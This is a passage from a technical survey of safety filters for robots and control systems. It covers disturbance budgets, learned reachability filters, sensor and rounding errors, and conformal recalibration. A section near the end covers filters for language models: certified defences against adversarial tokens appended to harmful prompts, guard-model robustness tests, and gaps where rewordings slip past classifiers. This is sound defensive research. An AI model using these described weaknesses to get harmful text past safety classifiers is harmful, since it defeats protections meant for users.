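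If the disturbance adds a term Ed to the plant's equation and ℓ(d) = ½‖d‖², the minimum over d is −½‖∇J E‖². If the plant's equation is also linear in u, so is the constraint, and the problem is a quadratic program. When the disturbance enters through the actuators, −½‖∇J E‖² is the term that input-to-state safe filters add, with ε = 2.

This budget-aware filter must know the disturbance to add up A, and harmless disturbances can use up its guarantee. Suppose D is 0.5 m/s and a robot's brakes hold it still against a wind of 0.1 m/s². After five seconds A reaches D and the guarantee ends, even though the robot hasn't moved. By then the filter also lets the robot go much closer to the wall. The switching filter doesn't have this weakness.

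### A limit on each push or on the total

The budgets in earlier sections limit the size of the disturbance at each moment but not how long it lasts. A total budget allows a push of any size if it is short enough. The table illustrates the difference with two pushes on a robot that is 1.33 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, which puts it at the edge of the region certified for pushes of up to 0.5 m/s². Each push is just enough to make the robot reach the wall despite full braking.

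| Push | Size | Total effort, ℓ = abs(d) | Total effort, ℓ = ½d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, until the robot stops (1.33 s) | 0.5 m/s² | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Shove lasting 0.1 s | 3.2 m/s² | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The shove is more than six times the size the certificate covers, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Raising the budget to 3.2 would leave no region to certify, because the brakes cannot withstand a lasting push of that size. A total budget of 0.5 m/s covers the shove and requires only that the robot be 1.56 m from the wall when moving at 2 m/s.

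*LEAP-CBF* runs this comparison on a system of the same form, in which a controller accelerates a point towards or away from a boundary. The disturbances briefly exceed the limit that the reachability filters assume, but their total stays below D. In the displayed runs, the total-effort filter had no collisions, but a reachability filter that ignored disturbances and two robust versions with different limits all had some. The safest robust versions were as safe as the total-effort filter but intervened more.

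The test favours the total-effort filter, since the disturbances satisfied its assumption and violated those of the other filters. It shows the drawback of describing brief shocks by their peak size. A long, weak push would reverse the result, because its total eventually exceeds any D, while a filter that assumes a limit on each push can withstand it forever.

Limits on perturbations accumulated over time predate *LEAP-CBF*, as So, Yu and Fan acknowledge. For example, *Backward Reachability using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2020) passes the input and output of the unknown part of a system through a filter and bounds a quadratic expression of the result over time. This can describe delays and missing dynamics as well as pushes. *LEAP-CBF* adds, for each state, a number that a safety filter can compare with a budget.

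### Learning the value

A formula like 2√p − v exists only for very simple systems, so So, Yu and Fan approximate J by reinforcement learning.

1. Start with a random fallback policy.
2. Train an opponent to drive the system to failure at the least total effort. A second network, the critic, learns how much effort the opponent needs from each state.
3. Hold the critic fixed and train the fallback policy in runs without disturbances, so that the lowest J it passes through is as high as possible.
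4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. One pass was enough in all their experiments.
5. Train the opponent again against the final fallback policy and refine the critic on its runs.

The opponent acts partly at random during training. Since every push costs something, it might otherwise settle on never pushing at all.

Two more networks handle the extreme cases. One predicts whether the fallback policy fails without any disturbance. If so, J is set to zero. The other predicts whether the trained opponent can cause a failure at all. If the prediction is no, the estimate is set to a large fixed number instead of infinity.

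The errors that matter most make states look too safe. Any attack the opponent finds costs at least J, so if it misses the cheapest attack, the estimate is too high. If it finds no attack, the state gets the highest score available, even though one may exist. Discounting, which counts later pushes at less than their full cost, lowers the estimate, but not necessarily enough to offset this error. Yu and Fan therefore state that their guarantees hold for the exact J and don't automatically extend to the learned one. They suggest verifying the learned certificate in future work.

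### Tests of the learned filter

In three simulated tasks, So, Yu and Fan compared the filter with four others: learned reachability filters with and without a disturbance in training, and hand-designed barrier functions with and without a robust margin. They ran each filter 200 times at each of 40 settings, which combined 20 safety thresholds with two values of α. They used the smoothed switching filter because the budget-aware one needs A.

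A car moving at constant speed has to get past a round obstacle to reach a goal while random errors, each lasting about half a second, disturb its steering. With each filter at its fastest setting that was safe in at least 95 per cent of runs, the car reached the goal sooner with the total-effort filter than with the others as the noise grew. The total-effort filter lets the car pass close to the obstacle when it is heading in a safe direction.

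In the crowd task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s crosses 12 m among five agents that move at 0.9 m/s. When an agent comes within sensing range, an adversary briefly pushes it towards the robot. The total-effort filter, trained with no limit on the size of a push, had the best trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching the finish line. The robust reachability filter needed tuning because it was not safe enough with a small assumed disturbance, and the robot made too little progress with a large one.

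In the delay test, six agents swapped places while their actual acceleration lagged behind the command, a fault absent from training. The total-effort filter again had the best trade-off. The robust reachability filter kept up at moderate lags but degraded sharply at larger ones.

Another test used a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which had 30 seconds to walk through four waypoints while a small drone turned towards it at random moments. In training, the drone had always flown straight. The robot had the highest safety rate and finished closest to the last waypoint under the total-effort filter, with the robust reachability filter second. In one pair of runs, the drone turned into the robot's path, and the robot collided under the non-robust reachability filter but not under the total-effort one.

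The results agree across four quite different tasks. But So, Yu and Fan mainly present the comparisons as curves, and they compare the best settings of each filter after running all of them, whereas an engineer would have to choose a threshold beforehand. With 200 runs, an observed safety rate of 95 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 91 per cent.

The tests don't check the theorem. Steering noise continues for as long as the car drives, so its total effort eventually exceeds any fixed D. The filter may still work well because only the effort within one stretch under the fallback policy counts. Nobody measured that effort in the experiments, so we don't know whether the runs stayed within the budget that the threshold represents.

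### Dependence on the fallback policy and the cost

J depends on the fallback policy as well as the state. If the policy brakes at 1 m/s² when the robot could brake at 2 m/s², J at 2 m and 2 m/s is zero instead of 0.83, and the filter treats a recoverable state as unrecoverable. A poor fallback policy therefore makes an exact filter too cautious but not unsafe. J also depends on the robot model. The quadruped model in So, Yu and Fan is a point that moves forward and turns, so J measures the effort needed to push that point into a collision and does not cover a shove that makes the real robot fall over.

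The choice of cost ℓ matters just as much. In the table above, the shove has about half the cost of the steady push when ℓ is the size of the push, but three times the cost when ℓ is the square of that size. A filter with a total budget of 0.3 in squared units would guard the robot against the steady push but not the shove, although the shove adds less speed. The squared cost is convenient because it makes the budget-aware filter a quadratic program. It suits perturbations that spread over time, such as wind, but understates the danger of a short collision with another robot.

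## What if the perturbation is of a kind the certificate does not model?

The budgets so far, whether they limit each push or the total, all describe disturbances to the machine's motion. A filter can also fail without any such disturbance. Suppose the car certified for a wind of 0.2 m/s², whose barrier function is h = 1.6p − v², drives in still air with a distance sensor that reads 12 m too far. When the sensor shows 50 m, the filter accepts speeds of up to 8.9 m/s. At that speed the car needs 40 m to stop, but the wall is only 38 m away. Even if the car brakes fully, it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

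The allowance for wind also happens to cover some sensor error. On a calm day it covers an error of up to a fifth of the displayed distance, which is 10 m when the display shows 50 m but only 2 m when it shows 10 m. A constant offset therefore exceeds the allowance once the car is close enough.

A filter can fail inside its budget for reasons other than wrong readings. It may rely on dynamics that a network learned imperfectly, or the computer running it may round its results or update too rarely. *LEAP-CBF* tested another such fault, actuator lag. Filters for language models can likewise fail when a text is changed in ways the certificate does not model.

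### Wrong state estimates

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* treats a wrong state estimate as a push. For the robot that sets its own speed, the filter sends u = −2x + 0.2, where x is the distance to the line. If the sensor reads 0.1 m too far, the command comes out 0.2 m/s lower, and the robot moves exactly as if something were pushing it towards the line at 0.2 m/s. That uses up the whole budget. With α = 10 instead of 2, the same misreading acts like a push of 1 m/s. The size of the push is the sensor error times the steepness of the controller, meaning how fast its action changes with the state, so a filter that brakes late and hard needs better sensors.

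The paper's robust condition adds a term such as γ₁z + γ₂z² to the barrier condition, where z = ‖L_g h‖ and the engineer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. The linear part works like an ordinary budget. As long as the error in the action is at most γ₁, the certified region stays forward invariant. The quadratic part is the input-to-state term, with γ₂ in place of 1/ε, and it limits how far the system strays when the error d is larger than γ₁. If α(h) is α times h, the system satisfies

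h ≥ −(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α).

For sensor errors, the theorem gives the same two outcomes up to a maximum error, and no bound beyond it. An engineer can build the filter without knowing the size of the sensor error, but needs to know it to tell which outcome applies. An older method, the measurement-robust barrier function, starts from a known error bound and keeps the original region, but such a function may not exist even where an ordinary barrier function does.

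### From an image to a set of states

An error bound is hard to obtain when a neural network estimates the state from camera images, because a tiny change to the image can change the estimate a lot. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses a verifier to recompute the bound in every control cycle.

1. Assume that noise or an attacker has changed each pixel by at most ε. The true image then lies in a known box around the received one.
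2. Propagate straight-line bounds through the estimator network over this box. This gives a range for each state variable.
3. Widen each range by the largest error the network makes on unaltered images. The true state lies somewhere in the resulting set.
4. Pass the proposed action if the reachability value V stays at or above zero for every state in the set and every disturbance in the ordinary budget. Otherwise, send the action whose worst case over the set is best.

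Sometimes no action works for every state in the set. The theorem still protects the true state if, near the edge of the certified region, one direction of control is safe for all the states in the set. For an aircraft close to the left edge of a runway, that direction is right. The true state has some safe action because it is inside the region, and steering fully right is at least as good as that action. The theorem also requires the set to be small compared with the region, which the filter has to check while it runs. The proof covers machines that have a single control input or that engineers can split into parts with one input each.

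In the first test, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s along a runway that extends 10 m either side of its centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.021 drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway, and its calculation took about 0.03 seconds of each 0.1-second cycle. Over one 3 m stretch, the set of possible states extended past the runway's edge. The filter applied full right rudder there, and none of 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the images left the runway.

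In the second test, a vehicle measures its distance to four landmarks, and an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.05. The attacker pulls the position estimate towards the centre of a 10 m square, so the vehicle drifts outwards. The vehicle left the square in some runs with an ordinary reachability filter, but in none with GUARDIAN. When most of the landmarks stood along one diagonal, the readings fixed the vehicle's position poorly in some places, so the verified set grew there and the filter became more cautious. A single error bound for the whole square would have had to use the error from the worst spot everywhere.

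Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function methods on a system with one state variable x, which has to stay between −1 and 1. Near −1, a small error in the sensor reading shifts the estimate of x by about four times the size of the error. Near 1, it hardly shifts the estimate at all. The robust barrier function from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* assumes a single error size, so it was equally cautious at both ends. An adaptive version of it crossed the lower limit. The measurement-robust barrier function used the same sets as GUARDIAN but kept further from the limits. When Rober and colleagues doubled the reading error from 0.1 to 0.2, the measurement-robust filter's optimisation failed at some steps, and the other two methods no longer guaranteed the original limits. GUARDIAN stayed within them. The comparison favours GUARDIAN somewhat, because the other three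 methods were not designed for attacks.

In this small system, the set of possible states can reach one end of the range without breaking the guarantee, but not both, because no single action is safe if the system could be at either end. With this sensor, it would take a reading error of roughly 0.75 for the set to reach both ends.

GUARDIAN adds a second budget to the one for disturbances, which limits the change in each pixel to ε. This limit suits sensor noise and small deliberate changes, but fog or a dirty lens can change some pixels by much more than ε. Step 3 depends on an error bound that engineers establish after training, and that bound can be trusted only for images like the ones they used.

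### Dynamics that a network has learned

A robot can use a world model to learn dynamics from recordings when they are hard to write as useful equations, such as those of a fried egg sliding off a spatula. A world model is a set of networks that compress camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predict how z changes with each action. A latent safety filter computes a reachability value on z and replaces actions that lead to failure.

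Oil on the spatula is a disturbance, but z has no entry for oil, and a limit of 0.2 on changes in z would have no physical meaning. The world model does predict a spread of possible next states, because the same action sometimes had different outcomes in its training data. The simplest filter averages the value over this spread, so it can pass an action that usually works but sometimes flips the egg.

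*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) allows a disturbance to shift the predicted distribution towards failure, within two limits. First, the shifted distribution must stay close to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Second, the resulting states must resemble the training data, according to a separate network that scores how unusual a state is. Without the second limit, the disturbance can produce states that match no physical situation, such as a block falling in an impossible way.

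They set the thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. For the divergence, they take runs held back from training and record the largest gap in each run between the model's prediction and what the cameras then showed. With 1,000 runs and a permitted miss rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-largest of these gaps. A new run under the same conditions then has at least a 99 per cent probability of staying at or below the threshold throughout.

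The method was tested on a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s past a round obstacle while a disturbance changes its velocity by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. The world model was trained on images of the car, and a grid solver computed the true unsafe states for comparison.

| Disturbance the filter assumes | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None (average outcome) | 33.7% | 0.0% |
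| Calibrated threshold | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Half the calibrated threshold | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Twice the calibrated threshold | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated, without the check for unusual states | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Misjudging the threshold by a factor of two would produce a filter that either misses a quarter of the unsafe states or rejects nearly three quarters of the safe ones. Experience would give an engineer some warning of such a mistake if the budget were in newtons, but an engineer has little except data for choosing a limit on the divergence between latent distributions. With the threshold doubled, the filter rejected only 12.6 per cent of the safe states on a second version of the car, whose steering reversed at random.

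The calibrated filter also prevented more failures in operation. Seo and Bajcsy ran each filter on 1,000 action sequences, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance. On the drifting car, the failure rate was 21.8 per cent with the averaging filter and 2.1 per cent with the calibrated one.

They then simulated a robot arm that tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third, with friction and mass changing from run to run. With one controller, the arm failed in 54 per cent of runs both without a filter and with the averaging filter, but in only 19 per cent with the calibrated filter. With the filter that lacked the check for unusual states, the arm never completed the task. The calibrated filter helped a second controller less, with failures falling from 42 to 24 per cent. It also helped when friction and mass stayed fixed, because the cameras don't show everything and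 the model is imperfect. There, the first controller failed in 18 per cent of runs with the calibrated filter and 39 per cent with the averaging filter. Seo and Bajcsy report that failures fell from 44 to 13 per cent on a real arm serving a fried egg from spatulas with three different surfaces.

However, the 99 per cent is the probability that the model's prediction errors stay below the threshold in a run like the calibration runs, not the probability of staying safe. The filter's value, the fallback policy and the worst-case disturbance all come from trained networks that no verifier has checked. The probability is also an average over all runs, so the errors may exceed the threshold much more often with an unusually heavy egg. Seo and Bajcsy add that the search for bad outcomes leads the model away from the calibration states, which may weaken the coverage, and that the search can't find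 an outcome the model never learned. The real arm had only 50 calibration runs, too few for conformal prediction to guarantee a miss rate below about 2 per cent. One response to changing conditions is to recalibrate while the robot works, which the next section covers.

### Between two control steps

The continuous-time proof of the barrier condition assumes that the filter updates its action at every instant, but a computer updates it at intervals and holds each action until the next update. In the earlier example of the car without wind, at 50 m and 9 m/s, h = 2p − v² is 19 and the filter allows an acceleration of 0.06 m/s². If the computer updates only once a second, h falls to −0.06 after one second, and the car then hits the wall at about 0.24 m/s even under full braking. With continuous updates, h would still be about 7 or more.

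When the filter checks, h is 19, so it lets h fall at 19 per second. The car then keeps losing h at that rate until the next update, even though h has shrunk. With ten updates a second the error is small, and after the first tenth of a second h is 17.1 instead of the 17.2 it would be with continuous updates.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, treat the error between updates as another disturbance, which grows in proportion to the interval. A stricter barrier condition could absorb it, but they leave the size of the extra margin to future work. In their simulation, two of 150 undisturbed trials (1.3 per cent) crossed the safety margin, which the continuous-time theorem rules out. They consider sampling a plausible cause because their condition changes very quickly near the margin, but they have not tested this by shortening the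 interval.

Discrete-time certificates such as those of Wang, Wu and Singh avoid this error because their proof assumes that the action stays constant for a whole step. But they cover only the states at the steps, so a spacecraft with one-second steps could in principle touch the failure set between two steps.

### Rounding in the controller and in the verifier

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) treats the rounding error of the chip that runs a network as a bounded perturbation of the controller's output, like the error from an inaccurate motor.

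A correct safety proof may tolerate no rounding error at all. One example is a robot that can only move towards a wall and chooses a new speed v every T seconds. In exact arithmetic, any v with Tv ≤ p is safe, because the robot travels at most its distance p to the wall before it can choose again. At the wall, only v = 0 is safe, so any rounding error that increases v causes a collision. Stopping short of the wall doesn't help, because further errors carry the robot the rest of the way. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem. If it chooses v so that T(v + δ) ≤ p, errors of up to δ are harmless, as long as δ is at most half its top speed.

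Teuber and colleagues therefore first check that in every state the safety rules leave some action that stays safe under an error of δ. They then verify that the network always picks such an action. Finally, a tool called Daisy generates fixed-point code, which stores values with a set number of binary digits after the point, and chooses enough digits to keep the total error provably below δ. For a simple controller for the robot, 32-bit code has a worst-case error of about 0.000005. The proof tolerates an error of 0.25, so 17 bits are enough, which cuts each calculation from 68 clock cycles to 30.

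The same check exposed a gap in an existing proof for a car following another car. The proof relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, which no real car does. Teuber and colleagues revised the rules and verified a network with over 12,000 parameters for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Allowing for the error raised the verification time from 2 to 9 minutes. Some networks choose among a few fixed actions, such as advisories to a pilot, and even a tiny error changes the choice for inputs near the boundary between two actions. The verifier then has to show that this happens only where both choices are safe. According to Daisy's analysis, two networks of this kind for aircraft collision avoidance needed 42 bits.

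The new budget δ has to cover the total difference between the computed command and the real one. If the robot's motor alone is off by 0.25, none of the budget is left for rounding error.

Verifiers also make rounding errors. Many use floating-point arithmetic, which usually keeps about 16 significant digits, so 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 instead of 1. If a verifier finds that a condition holds with a margin of 0.0000001, this is a proof only if its accumulated rounding errors are smaller than that margin. Otherwise, it may return "verified" for a network that violates the condition in exact arithmetic. The deployed program can also differ from the one the verifier analysed, for example by adding the same numbers in another order.

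A verifier can guard against its own numerical errors by rounding every bound in the cautious direction or by using exact fractions. An engineer can also require a margin well above the expected rounding error. These precautions matter most for the largest certified budgets, because a binary search for the largest δ that passes ends where the margin is close to zero.

### Filters for text

A filter in front of a language model checks text instead of motor commands. Typically, a classifier scores each prompt, and the filter blocks those scored as harmful. Changes to a text can't be measured with a physical norm, as the wind's 0.2 m/s² was, so a certificate needs another unit. The best-known early certificate counts tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

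*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced this certificate with a filter called erase-and-check. The filter runs the classifier on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the classifier labels any of them harmful. If someone adds up to d tokens to a request that the classifier labels harmful, one of those versions is the original request, so the filter still blocks the prompt. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

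The number of versions the filter must check depends on where the added tokens may appear. If up to 20 tokens may be added, all at the end, it must check 21 versions. If up to three may appear anywhere in a 30-token prompt, it must check 4,526. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* covers three such settings and identifies running time as the main limitation.

Checking more versions also causes more false alarms. If the classifier had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each version, independently of the others, the filter would block 2 per cent of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 99 per cent with 4,526. Versions of one prompt resemble each other, so the real rate is lower, but the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as d grows.

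The proof does not cover longer additions. It does not cover rewordings either, because erasing tokens from a reworded request does not recover the original. It also covers only requests that the classifier recognises as harmful in their plain form. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models that have no certificates. The model with the highest overall accuracy scored 91.0 per cent on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8 per cent on new ones. Erase-and-check relies on the classifier's verdicts, so it can't correct such a weakness.

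*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) checks the classifier itself. It describes harmful content as regions in a numerical space, so a rewording can fall in the same region as the original. A verifier looks for points in each region that the classifier would let through. The paper tested three classifiers trained for the purpose, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the verifier found such a point in every box-shaped region for all three. These points are not necessarily attacks, because they may not correspond to any text. A second certificate, based on a statistical model of where harmful content lies, covered 90 per cent of harmful content for the GPT-2 classifier, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. A stricter threshold raised BERT's figure to 100 per cent, but stricter thresholds generally also block more harmless text.

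Singh and colleagues steer a language model's output as it generates text. They treat the model's transformer as a plant, with network depth as time and each token as a moving point. A classifier scores the toxicity of the last token, and h is a threshold minus that score. The filter acts on the first token, which affects the last one only indirectly, so the barrier condition needs two derivatives of h. An ordinary barrier filter lets h stay just above zero, but theirs keeps h above a fixed margin and drives it back up whenever it falls below a higher target.

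The guarantee has an explicit disturbance budget, which covers errors in the steering. If the engineer knows the largest error δ, tightening the condition by a term proportional to δ preserves the full guarantee. Without tightening, the guaranteed lower bound on h falls gradually as δ grows, and the theorem guarantees the margin only up to a value δ* that the engineer can compute in advance.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a model with two tokens that move around a circle. Without disturbances, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but the typical steering effort was 56 times as large. Under adversarial disturbances of up to 0.1, the score crossed the threshold in 18 per cent of 40 trials, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary filter. At 0.2, the rates were 65 and 78 per cent. They write that these simulations do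 not confirm the budget δ*.

They also don't cover deployed language models. A real model has separate layers instead of continuous depth, rounds its numbers and usually picks each next token partly at random, and the theory includes none of this. It also assumes that steering can be as strong as necessary and that the classifier is smooth. If the real classifier isn't smooth, the filter can use a smooth copy. As long as the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than η, the real classifier keeps the margin minus η. This requires a proof of that bound for every possible input, which makes η another budget.

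Erase-and-check's budget covers changes to the prompt but not what the model then writes. In Singh and colleagues' method, the prompt only sets the starting state, and the guarantee excludes prompts that start too close to the threshold or move towards it too fast. Both certificates define harm by the classifier's score, so a harmful text that the classifier scores as harmless violates neither.

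## Can the budget be estimated or checked while the system runs?

In the methods described so far, engineers fix the budget before the machine starts work. The car at the wall has no sensor for wind, but the wind changes how the car moves. If full braking should slow the car by 1 m/s in a second but slows it by only 0.6, something is pushing the car forward at 0.4 m/s². A filter can compute this difference in every cycle and adjust its budget to match.

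### Disturbance observers

A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance by running a copy of the model alongside the machine, with the current estimate included. For example, if a car keeps getting ahead of its copy, the observer raises the estimate until the two move together. The disturbance can also be found by subtracting the acceleration the model predicts from the real one, but most machines measure position, and computing acceleration from positions amplifies sensor noise.

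*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) uses an observer of this kind on a robot arm with seven joints. Its one setting is the bandwidth ω, and a higher ω makes the estimate react faster but lets more sensor noise through. The paper's equations imply that if the disturbance never changes faster than r per second and the position readings are exact, the settled estimate is off by at most 3r/ω. With ω = 30 per second and a wind that changes by at most 0.1 m/s² each second, the error is at most 0.01 m/s². The filter can then correct for the estimated wind and keep a margin of 0.01 in its barrier condition, instead of always allowing for 0.4. The racing filter that takes tyre grip as an input needs a similar estimate.

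The limit r matters a lot. If the wind jumps from 0 to 0.4, this observer still underestimates it by 0.17 after 0.1 seconds and by 0.02 after 0.2 seconds.

The estimate also describes only the present wind, but stopping the car depends on the wind throughout the stop. Many filters judge safety by simulating a fallback policy forward, as the drone filter of Knoedler and colleagues does for five seconds. An observer can supply the wind for that simulation, but the allowance for error must grow with every simulated second because the wind may change. With the numbers above, the allowance starts at 0.01 m/s² and reaches 0.51 m/s² after five seconds. If the estimate is zero and the engineer knows that the wind never exceeds 0.4 m/s², the fixed limit becomes tighter after about four seconds. Stopping from 10 m/s takes the car at least ten seconds, so the observer adds little for most of the stop.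 It would be much more useful for a machine that can stop within a second.

### Error bounds from past errors

Nobody knows r for a real robot arm, so Liu and colleagues estimate it with conformal prediction, the method that Seo and Bajcsy used to limit disturbances inside a world model. The calculation is simple. Suppose an engineer has recorded nine errors in the car's predicted deceleration, in m/s²:

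0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.25.

To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α from n errors, the engineer sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 80 per cent, this is the eighth of the nine errors, 0.14. If the next error arises under the same conditions as the first nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.14 only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. For 90 per cent, the bound is the ninth error, 0.25. For 95 per cent, the position is ten, but there are only nine errors, so there is no finite bound. The engineer needs at least 19 recordings to get one.

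The rule works for any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the ten errors is equally likely. On a day when the wind keeps rising, the newest error tends to be the largest, and the 80 per cent guarantee no longer holds. The rule also does not limit how large the errors can be in the other 20 per cent of cases.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that its theorem needs calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, and that the filter's interventions can violate this. An engineer who calibrates on runs of the nominal controller measures model errors at the speeds and distances that this controller tends to produce. Once the filter starts braking the car near the wall, the car spends its time in states where the brake model may be much less accurate. Adjusting the margin changes the actions again, which changes the errors.

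A very large margin doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, the most cautious of the five filters performed worst because it used its recovery policy too often.

### Recalibrating on a robot arm and a drone

For the arm, Liu and colleagues record how fast the disturbance changes. A thousand times a second, they compute the disturbance from the measured motion and divide its change since the last reading by the time between readings. They set r to a quantile, such as the 90th percentile, of the latest rates in a sliding window. They use r to compute the observer's error margin, and the filter tightens its barrier condition by that margin.

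In the safety test, the arm's hand had to stay within 0.3 m along one axis while following a path that went past that limit. The hand crossed the limit with an ordinary barrier filter. Adding the observer's estimate without an error margin reduced the violation but didn't eliminate it. With the sliding-window margin, the hand stayed inside and came closer to the limit than with a fixed margin computed from earlier recordings. Liu and colleagues report no repeated trials of this test. In a tracking test, they attached a partly filled water bottle to the arm after 15 seconds. The typical tracking error was about 4 mm with the observer, 9 mm with a trained network that predicted the disturbance, and 14 mm with neither.

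If r is known and correct, their theorem guarantees that the hand stays inside the limit. With the estimated r, they state that it stays inside with probability at least 1 − α, provided the readings in the window are exchangeable. This seems too strong, because conformal prediction gives that probability for one reading, while keeping the hand safe requires the bound to hold over many consecutive readings. At 1,000 readings a second, a miss rate of 10 per cent allows about 100 misses a second. Isolated misses probably do little harm, since the observer averages over many readings. But a bottle that suddenly starts to slosh causes a run of misses and breaks exchangeability.

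Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, replace the observer with a small neural network that learns the disturbance as a function of the state. Background training produces a new network about twice a second, while the controller chooses an action 100 times a second. Whenever a new network arrives, the program clears its list of errors and refills it with errors on fresh data, so it never tests a network on the data that trained it. It updates the error bound ten times a second.

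An error that is k steps old has the weight ρ^k, where ρ is below 1, so newer errors count for more and the bound can follow a changing wind. But the weights of all past errors add up to less than ρ/(1 − ρ), so under the weighted rule a finite bound exists only if ρ is larger than the required coverage. For 99 per cent coverage, an error from 100 steps ago must therefore still have more than a third of the weight of a new one. Weighting also doesn't restore the guarantee when the wind jumps, because right after the jump even the newest error comes from before it. Pan and colleagues nevertheless state the coverage as a full 1 − α, which they set to only 60 per cent in their simulations.

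The drone also cannot measure the disturbance directly, only its own state. One version of the method estimates the disturbance from the difference between successive states, so its guarantee is only as good as this estimate. The other uses a theorem to convert a bound q on the error in the predicted state into a bound on the error in the learned disturbance. If the true and learned disturbances are both constant, the bound on the disturbance error is 2q. But the proof adds up the error over one unit of time, whereas the algorithm takes q from predictions one sampling step ahead, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. If the network misses a constant push of 1 m/s², the predicted speed is off by only 0.01 m/s after one step. With time in seconds, the theorem then gives a bound of 0.02 m/s², although the actual error is 1 m/s². Counting time in steps corrects this and gives a bound of 2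 m/s².

Pan and colleagues report that their method was safer in simulation than either a robust filter or an adaptive one, under forces that pulled the robot towards an obstacle, pushed it away, or alternated. They also flew a 38-gram quadcopter past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s.

### Adjusting to every miss

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do without exchangeability by changing α as the system runs. Their filter scores each proposed action with a learned reachability network and switches to a learned fallback policy if the score, minus a margin q, is too low. After each step the program recomputes the score from the state the system actually reached. If the score was too high by more than q, the step counts as a miss. The program then updates the miss rate it uses to choose the next q:

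α_next = α_now + λ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 or 0, α is the target and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With their values, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the rate falls by 0.04 after a miss and rises by 0.01 otherwise. A lower rate means a larger q. The two movements cancel when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take the rate from 0.2 to zero, at which point q becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over until the rate recovers.

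The theorem holds for any sequence of errors, including one caused by a sudden change in the wind. With a starting value of 0.2, the share of misses after T steps differs from the target by at most 17/T. After 600 steps the share must be between 17 and 23 per cent, but the theorem doesn't limit it during the first 21 steps. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, covers only the average over time, so most of the misses may fall in the few seconds when the car is next to an obstacle. The program also checks the network largely against itself, so it may record no miss if the network is equally overoptimistic about two successive states.

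Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that sees two obstacles through an overhead camera. The table shows the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, with a learned safety value below the limit, across 16 runs. Speed and steering were exact in training, but three of the tests added random errors of up to 100 per cent to them.

| Disturbed in the test | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
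|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

These are violations according to the learned network, not collisions. In a harder driving task, runs of 1,000 steps had 287 such violations with no filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive margin at α = 0.1. The car reached about six goals per run without a filter and about one with either filter.

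### Margins that have to pass a test

A limit on the average risk can hide a dangerous stretch, so Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, aim to limit the risk in every step. Their margin c is in the units of the barrier function. The model predicts the next state for each action, and the filter allows the action only if it satisfies the tightened condition

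h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast h may fall. After the step the filter computes h again from the real state. The barrier loss Y is the amount by which h came out below its prediction, or zero if it didn't. If Y is at most c, then h is still at least (1 − γ)h(x), so a system that starts at h ≥ 0 stays there.

For the car at 50 metres and 9 m/s, h = 2p − v² = 19. The filter runs at ten steps a second with γ = 0.1. With no margin, it lets the predicted h fall to 17.1. A wind that adds 0.4 m/s² lowers the actual h to 16.4, so the barrier loss is 0.7. With a margin of c = 0.75, the filter would have required braking at 0.36 m/s², and h would have stayed above 17.1 despite the wind. The barrier loss includes every error in the model, so the engineer doesn't have to separate wind from worn brakes.

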